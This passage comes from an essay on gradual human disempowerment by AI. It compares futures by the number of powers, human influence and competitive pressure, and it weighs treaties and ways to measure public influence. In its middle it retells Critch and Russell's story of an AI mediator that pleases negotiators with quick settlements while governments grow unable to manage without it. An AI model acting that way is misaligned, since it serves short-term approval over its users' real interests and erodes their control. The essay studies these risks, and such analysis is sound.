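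| Many rivals | **Free rivals.** Twenty countries can defend themselves cheaply. Most keep human judges, police and soldiers, and are slightly poorer for it. | **Trading countries.** Voters elect parties that promise to slow automation. Each finance minister learns that the firms would move next door, and drops the plan. |
| Many bound by agreement | **Citizens' treaty.** Twenty countries let inspectors check that a person with time to think decides each arrest. Voters can change the treaty. | **Rulers' treaty.** Twenty governments limit one another's weapons, share surveillance data and send back each other's dissidents. They have been at peace for sixty years. |

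The mechanisms of gradual disempowerment push most directly towards the trading countries. There is some evidence for each mechanism, but nobody has yet seen them work together in one country. The evidence therefore gives reasonable support for the direction of change and much less for how far the world would go.

The world of free rivals is closest to the present, at least for people who live in democracies. It is the only one of the three good worlds with real examples, but those examples all come from a time when states needed people. Whether it could last depends mostly on the cost of defence and on how much growth a country gives up by keeping people in charge, and nobody knows either.

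The comfortable empire and the world republic both depend on a single power emerging, which is conjecture. If one did, and it no longer needed people, the comfortable empire would be easier to reach and harder to leave, because its rulers would not have to satisfy voters or fear rivals. The world republic is the most speculative of the six, since nobody has ever governed the whole world.

The citizens' treaty depends on inspections that no existing treaty provides for. It might also become too complicated for voters to follow. Critch and Russell tell a story about governments that use an AI mediator to settle their disputes. The mediator keeps negotiators happy by settling each one quickly, but the agreements grow so complex that governments can't handle foreign affairs without it. This mediator isn't serving its users well, but an obedient one might do the same if the negotiators wanted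 quick settlements.

The rulers' treaty has a rough historical precedent. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that they would act together against revolutions in other states, and the next year Austrian troops overthrew a constitutional government in Naples. The great powers stayed at peace with each other until the 1850s. Britain objected to the declaration and took in many exiles, so defeated revolutionaries had somewhere to go. A treaty that covered every country, with obedient AIs to enforce it, would leave them no refuge. Rulers who no longer depended on their people would have good reason to sign, and the treaty would be easier to negotiate than the citizens' treaty because it protects the people negotiating it.

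The table doesn't show how mixed real worlds would be. If nineteen free countries had 100 million people each and one unfree country had 2 billion, the public would have influence in 95% of the countries, but fewer than half of all people would share in it. The table also doesn't show how worlds change over time. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička criticises a model in which AI improves itself into a singularity and which openly assumes no outside disruption. He expects real trajectories to branch and reverse, so a world may not stay in one cell.

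The order of events also matters. A treaty that the free rivals signed this decade could lead to the citizens' treaty, because voters could insist on a say in it. If governments like those of the trading countries signed the same text thirty years later, the result might be the rulers' treaty.

### Three ways to change the scheme

The smallest change is to keep sorting futures first by the number of powers and add human influence as a second axis, as the table does. People could still use everything they have written about one power and many, and they would no longer mistake the trading countries for a success. But a grid makes its two axes look independent, and rivalry between powers is one of the things that erodes human influence. A grid also doesn't show how a world reached its cell, so that history is easy to overlook.

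Another option is to sort futures by human influence and treat polarity as one of its causes. People could then notice a loss of influence even if the number of powers stayed the same. To measure influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of what people read and watch comes from human creators, and how well ordinary democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. Critch and Russell want an institution to assess whether humanity can still shut down or redirect what they call the algorithmic economy. A government could try this on a small scale by having people run one automated service for a month each year and publishing what it cost.

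Influence is much harder to measure than the number of powers, though. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many systems have no outside reference point for judging alignment, and they list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. Influence is also a bad guide to the risk of war. In October 1962 the American public had plenty of influence over its government, and the world still came close to nuclear war because two superpowers were threatening each other.

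The third option is to sort futures by the strength of competition instead of the number of powers. Critch treats his robust processes as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules produce which behaviour. On this view, the number of players matters less than how the rules affect a player who slows down. One could measure competition by how much an actor loses each year by keeping people in charge. A water company with a local monopoly loses nothing. A hammer-maker that loses 30% of its customers a year has 17% left after five years. A country that grows at 5% while its rival grows at 10% loses about 4.5% of its size relative to that rival each year, and one that gives up only half a point of growth loses about 0.5%.

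This is the best of the three options for detecting competitive pressure wherever it occurs. It applies even to permit offices inside a world government, where counting powers would reveal no rivalry. It also shows where to act, since officials could look for the industries where caution is the greatest competitive disadvantage and impose binding rules on everyone there first. Used alone, though, it would badly mislead planners, who might rank the comfortable empire and the rulers' treaty among the safest worlds because both have very little competition between powers. It would miss the danger that a ruler with no competitors might still replace his officials with machines because machines never refuse him.

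For gradual disempowerment, it seems right to sort futures by influence and to list the strength of competition and the number of powers among the causes of that influence. The two-axis table is a good substitute where nobody can measure influence well, which is nearly everywhere for now.

### The case for counting powers first

The best argument for keeping polarity first is that it may be the one choice people can't reverse. In a world of many powers, a public that loses its influence may recover it, sometimes with outside help. Poland regained its independence in 1918, after the empires that had divided it collapsed. A singleton could suppress any such recovery, so if the public has no influence when one forms, it may never get any. On this view, people should settle whether there will be one power before they argue about anything else, because they could still try to correct other mistakes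 later.

The number of powers also affects how likely agreements are to hold. Suppose each member of a treaty has a 95% chance of keeping its word for a decade, whatever the others do. The chance that every member does so is 90% with two members, 77% with five and 36% with twenty. A singleton would not need such promises. The number of major powers is also easier to measure than the public's influence, since anybody can roughly count the powers today, while honest researchers could disagree for years about how much influence the public has.

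These are good reasons to ask about polarity early, and perhaps first for someone planning against a nuclear war or a coup, but they are weaker for gradual disempowerment. A singleton's permanence is a danger only if it shuts people out. A world republic able to defeat every threat to its own elections might be the safest of the six worlds. The chance to recover is also less certain than Polish history suggests, because the Poles regained their country when armies and factories still needed people. If machines do the work of soldiers and factory workers in every country, a public that has lost its influence may not get a second chance, even in a world of many powers.
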